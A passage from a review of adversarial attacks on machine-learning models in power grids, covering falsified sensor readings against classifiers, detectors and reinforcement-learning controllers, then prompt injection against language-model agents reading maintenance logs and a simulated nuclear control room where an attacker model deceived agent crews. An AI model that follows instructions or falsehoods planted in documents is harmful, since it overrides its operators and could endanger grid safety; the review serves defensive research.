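Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, studied a classifier that judges whether voltages will stay stable in the first seconds after a fault. It was right about 99.9 per cent of the time on data from a simulated 39-bus network. They then altered the voltage readings from phasor measurement units. Even an attacker with partial knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to about 20 per cent with the Carlini-Wagner method, and iterated gradient methods made it fail completely as the changes grew. Stable and unstable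 cases were almost equally common, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Accuracy fell well below that because the attacks were reversing the classifier's answers.

The changes were 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05 per unit. Li and colleagues describe all three as within the normal error of phasor measurement units under the relevant technical standard. The standard's basic limit on total error in steady conditions is 1 per cent, so this description fits the smallest change better than the other two. The limits on size also do not require the altered voltages to be consistent with one another, so some of the attacks might have failed on a grid that checks these readings against the network model.

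Li and colleagues did not test black-box attacks, which they say pose a "limited threat level" in power systems. They reason that such attacks need many queries, reveal little about the model and are easy to detect. Ren and colleagues challenge this with a transfer attack that makes no queries.

The target is a detector that identifies which transmission lines someone has physically sabotaged. In the simulation, the attacker disconnects or damages lines in one area and blocks the measurements from that area. The attacker also falsifies readings from neighbouring buses so that the detector misses damaged lines and reports intact ones as damaged. To choose the false readings, the attacker trains a substitute model on local measurements and intercepted past outputs from the detector. The substitute matched 88 to 89 per cent of the real detector's decisions.

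In the main tests, the attacker could alter up to nine readings by up to 25 per cent each. Ren and colleagues scored the detector by F1, which equals 1 when the detector finds every damaged line without raising a false alarm, and falls as misses or false alarms increase.

| False readings | F1, 30-bus network | F1, 118-bus network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Random changes | 0.72 | 0.71 |
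| Best attack that queries the detector | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Attack without queries | 0.52 | 0.63 |

The attack without queries did several times as much harm as random changes. It also did slightly more than attacks that queried the detector, except with 12 or 15 altered readings on the 30-bus network, where the query attacks did more. On that network, the share of intact lines that the detector reported as damaged rose from 5 to 50 per cent, which could waste a lot of a repair crew's time.

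Before the attacker added false readings, the detector found every damaged line in only 258 of 1,000 test cases on the 30-bus network and 408 of 1,000 on the 118-bus network. The attack made it miss at least one line in 74 per cent of those 258 cases and 46 per cent of those 408.

The disagreement with Li and colleagues is partly about terms. They define a black-box attacker as someone who learns about the model only through queries, and a "gray-box" attacker as someone with some knowledge of the model's inputs and outputs, which is closer to the attacker in Ren and colleagues' experiment. The experiment still undermines the argument that an attacker without the model's internals must send many suspicious queries, because the attacker used recorded outputs instead.

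It does not show that such an attack would be easy, because the attacker must reach physical lines, block an area's measurements, alter readings next to it and collect the detector's past outputs. The stated limits cover the number and size of the changes but do not require the readings to satisfy the power-flow equations, and a change of 25 per cent may well produce a large residual. Ren and colleagues recommend adding power-flow consistency checks, authenticating the most influential readings around the blocked area, and encrypting the detector's confidence scores or reporting them less precisely.

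### Explanations as a guide for attackers

Like confidence scores, explanations of a model's recommendations can help an attacker. Operators may want to know which inputs led to a recommendation, but the same explanation shows an attacker which inputs are worth falsifying. Sánchez Collado used explanation methods this way to place noise in training data. For a running model, an attacker would also want to know which changes the operator's detector is likely to miss.

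Chowdhury, Li and Wang (2026), in *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*, combine the two questions. They use Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution by adding it to different combinations of the other inputs and taking a weighted average of the resulting changes. They calculate these values for a surrogate of optimal power flow and for an autoencoder, which stands in for the operator's unknown detector. Each input's vulnerability is the ratio

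*V* = influence on the surrogate / influence on the autoencoder

Suppose one load has an influence of 10 on the surrogate and 10 on the autoencoder, while another has 6 and 2. An attacker who considered only the surrogate would choose the first load. But the ratios of surrogate influence to autoencoder influence are 1 and 3, so the second load is the better target, because changing it is much less conspicuous relative to its effect.

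To check the method, Chowdhury and colleagues altered each load separately. For each of six detectors, they found the largest change that the detector would miss and recorded how far that change moved the generator settings. They then compared the most vulnerable tenth of the loads with the tenth that each ranking had picked:

| Network | Agreement using influence alone | Agreement using the ratio |
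|---|---|---|
| 30-bus | 20 to 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 57-bus | 22 to 33 per cent | 78 to 89 per cent |
| 118-bus | 20 to 25 per cent | 70 to 75 per cent |

A random choice would agree about 10 per cent of the time, so on the largest network, choosing inputs by influence alone helped only modestly. An attacker who followed an ordinary explanation would often pick inputs that the detector monitors closely. Adding an autoencoder, which requires only records of normal operation, made the choice much better.

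The test changes one load at a time, so it does not show which combinations are most dangerous, and the weather example suggests that combinations matter more. Owners can also use the same ranking to decide which readings to protect first. Operators would find it harder to question bad advice without explanations, so owners may do better to show explanations in the control room and restrict access to the stored copies.

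### Why small changes are hard to notice

Each false temperature in the weather example is wrong by only half a degree, which is less than the error in many genuine day-ahead forecasts. A check on single readings strict enough to reject it would also reject a lot of good data. The evidence of an attack is that all ten errors are in the same direction.

A second weather service would help reveal this pattern. If both services have independent errors of 0.5 degrees at each station, the average difference between them over ten stations has a standard deviation of about 0.22 degrees. An attack that shifts one service by 0.5 degrees would stand out, but an alarm set at 0.5 degrees would also give false alarms on about nine days a year. Real weather would cause more false alarms, because a cold front that arrives late can make every station's forecast wrong in the same direction. Taking the median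 of three services might work better than an alarm, since an attacker would usually have to falsify two of them.

How quickly operators can check a model's output depends on what the model does. Engineers can check a power-flow surrogate by solving the power-flow equations, if they have time. Operators cannot verify a demand forecast until the forecast day, and even then an error of 150 megawatts may look ordinary on a large grid. Detailed simulation can check a stability classifier, but operators may need the classifier's result within seconds of a fault, before a simulation can finish.

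### Adversarial training

Since the changes are hard to detect, researchers have tried to make models less sensitive to them. Adversarial training writes the attack into the training problem:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner maximisation attacks each training example, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to perform well on the attacked examples. In practice, engineers approximate the inner maximisation with a few gradient steps and repeat the procedure as the model changes. A simpler version creates attacked examples in advance and mixes them with clean ones.

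A forecast with a straight-line response shows where the cost comes from. If *w*ᵢ is the number of megawatts that the forecast adds per degree at station *i*, and the attacker can shift each temperature by *ε*, the worst absolute error is

|ordinary error| + *ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … )

Training on this sum pushes the weights down. If it halved every weight in the weather example, from 30 megawatts per degree to 15, the attack would lower the forecast by 75 megawatts instead of 150. But if the whole region really became 4 degrees hotter, demand would rise by 1,200 megawatts and the forecast would rise by only 600, unless other inputs made up the difference. A defence against a small false change in temperature can therefore cause a much larger error in a heatwave.

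Li and colleagues continued training their stability classifier on a mix of attacked and clean examples. Its accuracy under attack recovered to about 95 per cent, but its accuracy on clean examples fell by up to 5 percentage points. At worst, a model that had made about one mistake in every 1,000 clean examples would make about 50.

Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the original classifier is right in 99.9 per cent of ordinary cases and 20 per cent of attacked ones, while the retrained classifier is right in 95 per cent of both. The retrained classifier makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 6 per cent of its inputs. Real attacks are surely much rarer, but an attacker can choose the moment when a wrong answer does most harm, so preventing one such mistake may outweigh many ordinary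 ones. An owner could also run both classifiers and do a slower check when they disagree.

The recovery to 95 per cent applies to the three attack methods that Li and colleagues used in training. It provides no evidence about other methods, or about changes larger than those in the training examples. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that a defence that stays fixed after installation is vulnerable to an attacker who studies it. They note that Carlini-Wagner attacks designed around a known defence have defeated several fixed defences.

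They favour extending moving-target defence to the models themselves. The operator keeps a pool of detectors with different decision boundaries, combines their votes and changes the pool over time, so that an attack designed for one set may not work on the next. Changing line reactances as well would allow a smaller pool and less adversarial training. However, variety alone may not be enough. The detector in Ren and colleagues' experiment combined three different types of model, and the attack still succeeded because the attacker's substitute model had learned from their combined past outputs. That combination never changed, so the experiment did not test how well the attack would work if the operator replaced the models before the attacker had collected enough outputs to train a substitute.

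## Experiments with altered observations in learned grid controllers

The forecasters, detectors and surrogates in the previous experiments supplied information, and a person or another program decided how to use it. A reinforcement-learning controller chooses the action itself. Engineers train it by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step it receives an observation (the latest readings from the grid), takes an action and earns a reward that reflects how well the grid is running. Because the action changes the grid, one false reading can affect later observations that nobody has falsified.

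### How one wrong choice grows

Suppose evening demand is rising and a controller has to relieve a line that is close to its limit. It can rearrange the connections at one substation in two ways, which shift power onto either a northern or a southern line. It picks the action that should leave the lower loading five minutes later. With invented numbers, the true loadings, as a percentage of what each line can safely carry, would be:

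| Minutes after the action | Northern line, if the controller switches north | Southern line, if it switches south |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96 | 97 |
| 10 | 97 | 101 |
| 15 | 98 | 105 |
| 20 | 99 | 109 |

With true readings, the controller predicts 96% for switching north and 97% for switching south, so it chooses the lower figure and switches north. If an attacker lowers the southern line's reading by 2 percentage points, the prediction for switching south falls to 95% and the controller switches south. The two actions look almost equal after five minutes, but demand is growing faster in the area that the southern line supplies.

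Two rules common in simulated grids then make matters worse. A controller that has switched a substation cannot switch it again for the next three five-minute steps, to protect the equipment from wear. A line that stays overloaded for three consecutive steps disconnects automatically, as *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) explains. The controller can switch the substation again at 20 minutes, just as the southern line disconnects. Its power moves onto the other lines, leaving the controller with a harder problem and one line fewer. One false reading can therefore do more harm here than in a demand forecaster, where it would have caused one slightly wrong forecast.

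Feedback can also limit the damage. With a shorter waiting period, the controller would have detected the southern line's rising load and switched back. A controller's ability to recover is therefore separate from how easily an attacker can mislead it.

### Grid2Op and its competitions

Most experiments on this kind of switching use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), it originated at RTE, the French transmission operator, which created a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The first, in 2019, used a 14-bus network. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still describes L2RPN as a major benchmark for this kind of control.

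*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that attracted more than 300 participants. Each controller ran a network for a simulated week in five-minute steps. It could change generators' output or choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. The run ended as soon as any customers lost supply. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, and completing the week scored 80, with up to 20 more points for reducing costs. On the track that tested robustness, an entry from the Chinese technology company Baidu won with an average of 59.

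That track included an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020), which sets out the design, states that the opponent could see the controller's observation but not change it. The organisers limited the opponent to one line at a time to keep the task realistic, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which covers the next competition. A high score therefore shows that a controller copes well with lost lines, but is little evidence of how it handles false readings.

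### A stronger opponent that still told the truth

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, replaced the random opponent with one trained by reinforcement learning to do as much harm as possible. They attacked the winning agents from KAIST and Baidu and the third-placed Nanyang agent, all from the 2020 competitions. The opponent could disconnect a line at most once every 50 steps, or about every four hours. It could choose from about a sixth of the lines, excluding any whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

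In runs of up to 864 steps (three days), Baidu's controller survived to the end when left alone. Under attack it lasted seven steps on average. For the KAIST controller, Pan and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which here meant continuing its training while the learned adversary disconnected lines. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 is the score for doing nothing on a grid that nobody attacks:

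| Adversary | Score before | Steps survived before | Score after adversarial training | Steps survived after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 738 | 56 | 864 |
| Random line | −72 | 65 | −24 | 308 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | −73 | 44 | −16 | 419 |
| Learned | −77 | 46 | −39 | 333 |

The extra training helped even without an attack, but the grid still blacked out after about 28 hours on average against the learned adversary. Random disconnections harmed the KAIST controller almost as much as chosen ones, so most of the original drop in performance came from simply losing lines. The adversary's choice of lines mattered more against Baidu's controller, which lasted 104 steps when the disconnections were random.

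Performance under normal conditions was a poor guide to robustness. In another test, the KAIST controller scored 48 without an attack and the Nanyang controller scored 3. When Pan and colleagues attacked both with an adversary trained against a weaker controller, the KAIST controller scored −23, below the Nanyang controller's −7.

These controllers received only accurate readings. The attack resembles control-interface hijacking more than an adversarial example, because on a real grid someone would have to open the breakers. Pan and colleagues did not test a conventional controller against the same attacks, so their results do not show that learned control made the grid more fragile.

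### Measuring robustness and resilience

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested an existing L2RPN-style controller that relieves overloaded lines on a 14-bus Grid2Op network. They falsified its observations but did not change the simulated grid. They wanted measurements that could support the robustness requirements of the EU's AI Act.

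By robustness they mean how well the controller keeps performing while its inputs are wrong. The simplest measure is the reward lost over a run:

Σ *R*ₖ(true inputs) − Σ *R*ₖ(false inputs)

where *R*ₖ is the reward at step *k*. They also count how many decisions change, how closely each new action resembles the original, how long the grid survives and how much reward the controller earns per action. The last measure exposes a controller that keeps the grid running only by switching equipment constantly.

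Tjhay and colleagues measure resilience, meaning recovery after a disturbance, by how long the reward keeps falling, how long it takes to climb back, and the area between the reward curves with true and false inputs. They also compare the grid's state with the state it would have reached on true inputs.

The results are averages over 35 runs of up to four weeks each, with three kinds of false input. Random faults set a single reading to zero or multiplied it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. A gradient-based attack changed readings by up to 10 per cent at every step. A learned attacker chose when to act and which of several kinds of change to make.

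| False inputs | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Similarity of new action (1 = identical) | Reward and survival compared with true inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20 per cent chance of a new fault per step | 6.1 | 0.005 | Above 90 per cent |
| Random, new fault every step | 33.7 | 0.004 | Not both above 90 per cent |
| Gradient-based | 1.7 | 0.240 | Above 90 per cent |
| Learned | 53.4 | 0.025 | Below 30 per cent |

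The learned attacker changed only about one in 19 of the controller's decisions, but the grid ran for less than a third of its usual time. Constant random faults changed about one in 30 and did far less damage. The gap in damage is much larger than the gap in changed decisions, so much of the learned attacker's effect must have come from choosing when to attack and what to target. The gradient-based attack altered the readings at every step but had almost no effect, because it changed few actions and the new ones were fairly similar to the originals.

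The comparison is not quite fair, because the learned attacker could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number. A simple range check would catch many such values. Tjhay and colleagues do not report how much of the damage came from these replacements and how much from changes within the 10 per cent limit.

The resilience figures also need careful reading. On average, the reward fell for about 35 to 40 hours before it began to recover. The learned attack produced fewer of these declines per 1,000 steps than any other attack, probably because a blackout ends the run and leaves no recovery to measure. An owner who looked only at the number of declines could therefore mistake the most dangerous attack for the mildest. When the grid survived the learned attack, its state took about 88 hours on average to return towards normal, more than twice as long as with the gradient-based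 attack. Tjhay and colleagues leave the thresholds for certifying a controller to future work.

### Building batteries

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) examined earlier whether falsified observations could escape statistical detection. The experiment attacked controllers that decide each hour how much to charge or discharge a simulated building's battery. The simulation used recorded weather and demand from California. When it was not under attack, a controller cut the building's electricity consumption to 88 per cent of what it would be with no controller.

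An ordinary gradient attack changed about 99 per cent of the actions but raised consumption only to between 91 and 93 per cent. Most of the new actions only made charging slightly faster or slower. Forcing the worst possible action every hour more than tripled consumption, but this required obvious changes to the readings, such as temperatures wrong by several degrees.

Broda-Milian and colleagues then sorted the actions into two groups, charging and discharging, and searched for small input changes that would move the controller to the opposite group. This attack reversed the decision of a controller with a continuous range of outputs in 96 per cent of hours, compared with 27 per cent for the ordinary attack. It reversed the decision of a controller restricted to 20 fixed settings in only 26 per cent of hours. A small input change can completely reverse a choice between fixed settings, as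 in the switching example, but most small changes do not alter it.

A version of the attack designed to be harder to detect made even smaller changes and excluded impossible values such as negative sunshine. It still raised consumption under the continuous controller by nearly 10 per cent, which cancelled most of the saving. The daily peak also rose, by 27 per cent of its level without a controller. With fixed settings, attacks that passed the same test raised consumption by about 3 per cent.

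The test for whether the true and false readings came from the same statistical distribution found no difference over a year. But Broda-Milian and colleagues found a clear difference when they compared the changes from one hour to the next. The attack had calculated each hour's false readings separately, so they varied more from hour to hour than real weather and demand. This is a useful way to detect such attacks, but it needs many readings, and an attacker who wanted one spike in demand might falsify only a few hours. The researchers also had the true readings for comparison, which a building's owner would not have.

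An attacker without the controller's parameters could train a copy of the controller on its past observations and actions. This worked, but the changes to observations needed to cancel the saving were large enough for the statistical test to detect.

### Voltage control

In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked a controller that sets inverters, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps on a simulated 123-bus local network. The attacker knew the controller's parameters and falsified its voltage readings. Over 50 simulated days, the number of voltages outside the permitted band rose from 650 without an attack to 3,000 with a one-step gradient attack and 5,437 with an iterative one.

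The average reward fell from −7 to −20 under the iterated attack and to −23 under the one-step attack, even though the iterated attack caused more voltage violations. The reward combines voltage with power losses and the cost of moving equipment, so an operator who judged the two attacks by reward alone would underrate the iterated one.

After adversarial training with the iterated attack, the controller had no violations under either attack, and its reward on true readings improved slightly. Training with the one-step attack left 257 violations under the iterated attack. The defence's strong results apply only to attacks within the size limit used in training.

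That limit was already loose, since it let the attacker shift each reading by up to 10 per cent of nominal voltage, while the permitted band extends only 5 per cent either side. A normal voltage could therefore appear far outside the band, which might prompt an engineer to check the meter.

Comparable experiments on frequency control appear to be rare. This is a significant gap because frequency can change within seconds, leaving little time to check a controller's actions. Some recent work uses learned controllers for defence instead. The controller in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) adjusts batteries to stabilise the grid after an attack, but it relies on voltage readings from every bus, which an intruder might still be altering.

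### Why a bad action looks ordinary

A controller acting on altered readings issues a valid command through the usual channel. In the switching example, both actions are legal and an engineer could defend either one. Someone would have to re-run the controller on the true readings to find the mistake, as in the feeder example.

Operators can't easily compare the action with a correct answer either. Marot and colleagues say that identifying the optimal response is almost impossible because there are so many combinations of actions. The three best controllers on the robustness track behaved very differently in the same scenarios. One typically made a single change and then waited, while another sometimes made as many as 15 changes in a row. Marot and colleagues describe some of the winner's moves as "seemingly super-human". To get much of the benefit of such a controller, operators would have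 to accept some surprising actions, but they would be easy to deceive if they accepted all of them.

A poor result is weak evidence that a controller received false information, because bad outcomes are also common without an attack. Chung and Zhang's original controller produced 650 voltage violations on true readings. Better information can sometimes even lead to a worse result. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), a simple controller occasionally did better with estimated demand than with the true values, because it reacted to current demand without planning its use of storage.

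### Action limits, fallback rules and simulation

An action limit blocks commands that would be unsafe or physically impossible. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) converts each output of a learned battery controller into one that respects hard operating limits, and uses the reward only to rank the permitted actions. This prevents the most extreme commands, but it would not stop the attack on building batteries, because charging at the wrong hour is permitted. A limit that depends on a reading, such as how full the battery is, can also fail if the attacker falsifies that reading. The waiting period in the switching example is also an action limit, and it protected the substation but delayed the correction.

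All the leading teams in the 2020 competition gave their controllers simple fallback rules, such as doing nothing when no line is close to its limit. This rule gives an attacker fewer opportunities to provoke a harmful action. But the attacker could exploit it by making an overloaded line look lightly loaded, so that the controller does nothing when it should act.

Simulation before execution is the best tested of these safeguards. The ten best entries on both tracks in 2020 all simulated candidate actions before choosing one, including those that used reinforcement learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built on this principle for a 2026 competition. The controller has no learned decision rule. It generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and checks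 over a longer period when a line is already overloaded. It completed 189 of 208 final scenarios, and 99 per cent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute step.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues switched off parts of the controller one at a time in 764 other scenarios to see which ones helped. The full controller completed 706 scenarios, compared with 688 without the longer check. An existing optimisation program completed 70 when used alone, compared with 152 when no action was taken, but removing it from the full controller reduced completions to 631. The program's proposals were useful when a simulation could reject the bad ones, although the full controller also had switching actions that the program lacked.

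These scenarios tested line outages rather than false readings, and the simulation starts from an observation an attacker might have altered. Simulating further ahead can still help. In the switching example, a ten-minute simulation on true readings gives peaks of 97 per cent for the northern line and 101 per cent for the southern. Lowering the southern reading by 2 points reduces the southern peak to 99 per cent, so the controller still correctly switches north. An attacker would have to lower the reading by more than 4 points, which is easier to notice. Starting the simulation from independent measurements would make the attack even harder.

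Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried adding learned components to earlier versions and found no detectable benefit, though they caution that this applies only to the models they tested. The result still gives some support to CISA's advice to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

### From the simulator to a working grid

Part of the 2026 controller's success came from a loophole. The simulated attacker abandoned an attack on a region if any line it could target there was already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept one such line disconnected in each of three regions whenever loading allowed. Across the 764 scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. They point out that a real attacker could choose another line and benefit from the lost spare capacity. The organisers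 of the 2021 competition had wanted an unpredictable opponent to stop entrants from adapting to it.

Grid2Op also simplifies what happens after a wrong action. It calculates a steady state every five minutes, but real protective relays can act in a fraction of a second and a disturbance can spread between two steps, so the simulator may understate the damage. It may also overstate the damage, because it ends the run when any customers lose supply, while real operators can disconnect some customers and keep the rest of the grid running. Controllers in the 2020 competition saw the complete state of the network at every step, without the delayed and missing readings of a real control room. A controller trained on such clean readings might react badly to ordinary measurement faults even without an attack.

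These experiments did not include a human operator who could refuse an action. Tjhay and colleagues intend their controller to recommend actions that a dispatcher can accept, question or replace, but they tested it without a dispatcher. *RL2Grid* (2025), another benchmark built on Grid2Op, notes that human operators currently make such switching changes manually, guided by past practice. A dispatcher might well stop a strange sequence of switches, but would have less reason to question the single plausible switch in the example.

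The attacker's access is the least certain assumption. Tjhay and colleagues justify their 10 per cent limit with an earlier finding that AC state estimation cannot detect changes up to that size. But on a well-metered network, uncoordinated changes of 10 per cent could still fail the residual test. An attacker could avoid the test by altering the data after state estimation, but only from inside the control centre's systems, where it might be simpler to send commands directly.

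Building batteries are easier to reach. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that two common protocols for energy devices let an intruder on the local network intercept and alter messages. One building has only a tiny effect on the grid, though, and they say an attacker would have to target many buildings or a very large consumer, such as an industrial park, to threaten grid stability.

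## Experiments with language-model agents that can reach grid controls

The controllers in the previous experiments read numbers and chose among actions that engineers had defined. A language-model agent also reads free text, such as an operator's request, a maintenance log or a procedure, and can use whatever software its owner connects to it. This suits the varied work of a control room, but it also lets a sentence in a document change what the agent does.

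### From a request to a command

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers surround it with a program that runs in a loop. The program sends the model its standing instructions, the operator's request and any relevant documents. The model replies either with an answer or with a request to run a particular tool on particular inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, until the model gives a final answer. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, write one step as

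*T*ₜ = *A*(*I*ₛ, *I*ᵤ, *H*ₜ₋₁, *C*ₜ)

where *T*ₜ is the tool call at step *t*, *A* is the agent, *I*ₛ the standing instructions, *I*ᵤ the user's request, *H*ₜ₋₁ the record of earlier steps and *C*ₜ any outside material, such as a document or an email.

In the feeder example, an operator might ask whether the cap on solar output can rise from 3 megawatts to 3.4. The agent reads that customers are using 1 megawatt, so the feeder would export 2.4. It runs a power-flow program, which calculates that the far-end voltage would be 4.8 per cent above nominal, just under the 5 per cent ceiling. An assistant reports this and leaves the operator to change the cap. An agent with command rights has an additional tool for sending the new cap to the inverters. Both may use the same model and differ only in whether the surrounding software lets it send commands.

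eGridGPT, a platform from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is an adviser. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, give the example of an operator who asks how the grid would behave just after a disturbance. The model writes a short program that fetches the necessary files and runs the study. If the results show cascading outages, it writes another program to look for a remedy, such as different generator outputs or a switching operation. The laboratory can check the answers on a simulator that includes a control-room model of western North America's grid, with about 16,000 buses. Choi and colleagues note that a model trained on past records does not know the current state of the network, so the tools have to supply live data. Those data are also where false information can enter.

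Some newer systems also only advise. C2E2, a project at Sandia National Laboratories funded by the U.S. Department of Energy, helps security staff identify when and where an attack is happening. Others are moving closer to operation. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) lists several research agents. GridMind runs optimal power flow and studies equipment failures, Grid-Orch studies local networks using dozens of tools, and Grid-Agent plans corrections when the grid violates a limit and tests them in simulation. Researchers increasingly favour a design in which the agent proposes an action, conventional software does the calculations, and a fixed check decides whether the action goes ahead. If an owner connected that check directly to SCADA, the agent would hold command rights.

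### Planted instructions and false numbers

Unlike a conventional program, which normally keeps its code apart from the files it reads, a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. A sentence in a maintenance log can therefore act as a command. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". An attacker can exploit it through prompt injection, either by typing misleading text as a user or by planting it in material that an honest user asks the agent to read. The second route matters more in a control room, where few people can use the agent directly but contractors, vendors and customers all supply documents.

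Planted text can affect which tool the model chooses, what inputs it gives the tool and how it interprets the result, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026). *Skill-Inject* (2026) cites evidence that widely used commercial assistants remain vulnerable, and notes that the security organisation OWASP ranked prompt injection first among threats to language-model applications in 2025.

Suppose a contractor's report on the feeder includes an instruction for any software that reads it to give voltages in volts. The operator has asked for percentages, but the agent answers in volts. Nothing on the grid changes, but the contractor's text has overridden the operator's request. If the agent could also set the solar cap, text in the report might influence the cap.

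Now suppose the report contains no such sentence, but a faulty meter shows customers using 1 megawatt when they are really using 0.6. The agent follows the operator's instructions and recommends a cap of 3.4 megawatts. True exports would be 2.8 megawatts, and the voltage would rise by 5.6 per cent. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not help, because the agent followed only the operator's instructions. An engineer using the same meter reading would make the same mistake. State estimation might detect the faulty meter, but it does not check the contractor's text.

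### Tests with planted text

In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) argued that it was crucial to evaluate the risks of language models before using them in critical infrastructure. Xia cites their work among threat studies that report bad data being injected into the models' inputs.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) examined a more recent use of language models, turning technical documents into structured records. It tested five models on six industrial tasks. In the one closest to grid operation, the models wrote maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attack succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials.

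That average depends heavily on the choice of models. The success rate was 10.7 per cent against a Claude Sonnet model, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o and more than 83 per cent against each of three small open models. An owner who chose a stronger model would avoid most of these attacks, but planted falsehoods would remain a problem. Claude Sonnet rarely followed planted requests to ignore its instructions, leave out information, change the format or leak data, but it accepted planted falsehoods in 45 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o accepted them in every trial. For maintenance work orders, planted falsehoods succeeded in 97 per cent of trials across all the models.

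Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction is so effective because correcting records is part of the job. A technician's note that an earlier temperature reading was wrong may be genuine, and a model that ignored all such notes would produce bad work orders. In such cases, a planted instruction is hard to distinguish from a false number. The researchers recommend comparing several sources before accepting a correction, which would also help against faulty meters.

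The attack worked in 57 per cent of trials when the text was inside a source document and 73 per cent when it was at the end of the model's instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to a control room, because an attacker can more easily supply a document than alter the instructions. The documents were synthetic, and a program judged success by searching the output for expected marks, so some of the false records might not have fooled an experienced technician.

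### A simulated control room

The models in those tests could only write text. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models control of a simulated nuclear power station. Five agents, all running on the same model, took the roles of a control-room crew, including a safety adviser and a senior operator with final authority. Minor actions took effect immediately, but more serious ones had to pass a set of fixed rules that stood in for a human supervisor.

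Another language model played the attacker and sent the crew up to ten messages per session. It posed as an outsider, a manager or a vendor, or spoke through a compromised assistant the crew could consult. After each message, it received some information about the crew's response and could adjust its approach. The attack succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this from the plant's state, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgment of the crew's answers.

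Lee and colleagues compared four models by replaying the same 149 recorded sessions against each. They had also run a larger experiment on two of the models, with 574 sessions each, in which the attacker wrote new messages.

| Model running the crew | Replayed sessions that ended in a lost safety function | Fresh sessions that did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 of 149 (11.4 per cent) | 23.7 per cent |
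| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 149 (8.7 per cent) | 37.5 per cent |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 of 149 (12.1 per cent) | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 of 149 (11.4 per cent) | Not tested |

Claude Haiku did best on the replayed messages but worse than GPT-5.4 mini on the fresh ones. The two sets of sessions were not matched, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Recorded messages cannot respond to a new crew, so the replay figures probably understate what a persistent attacker could do. None of the four models was its developer's most capable.

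Fifty sessions defeated at least one of the four models, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have largely different weaknesses, and that a panel of different models which must all agree might block many attacks. But the results are also close to what chance would produce. If each model had failed entirely at random at its observed rate, about 55 sessions would have defeated at least one model, and almost certainly none would have defeated all four. Each model also faced each session only once, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be luck, and a second run might show different weaknesses. A panel could still help, but the researchers describe their result for it as an upper limit on the benefit.

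The experiment also tested extra safeguards. With ten layers of rules in place and the plant running normally, adding the safety adviser cut the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent. Against Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. Each figure comes from 72 sessions, so the drop for GPT is too large to be chance, but the rise for Claude could easily be. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from supposed authorities that the GPT adviser vetoed, so a language model that reviews others can evidently be deceived by the messages it is meant to block.

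The plant was a simplified text simulation, and a nuclear crew's procedures differ from a grid operator's. No human crew received the same messages, so the results do not show whether language models are easier to fool than people.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a tool for testing agents closer to grid operation. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Users can change one part of a system at a time, such as its instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. Such tests could show whether a safeguard that works with one model still works after an upgrade. The July announcement describes the methods but reports no results.

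### Why a misdirected command looks legitimate

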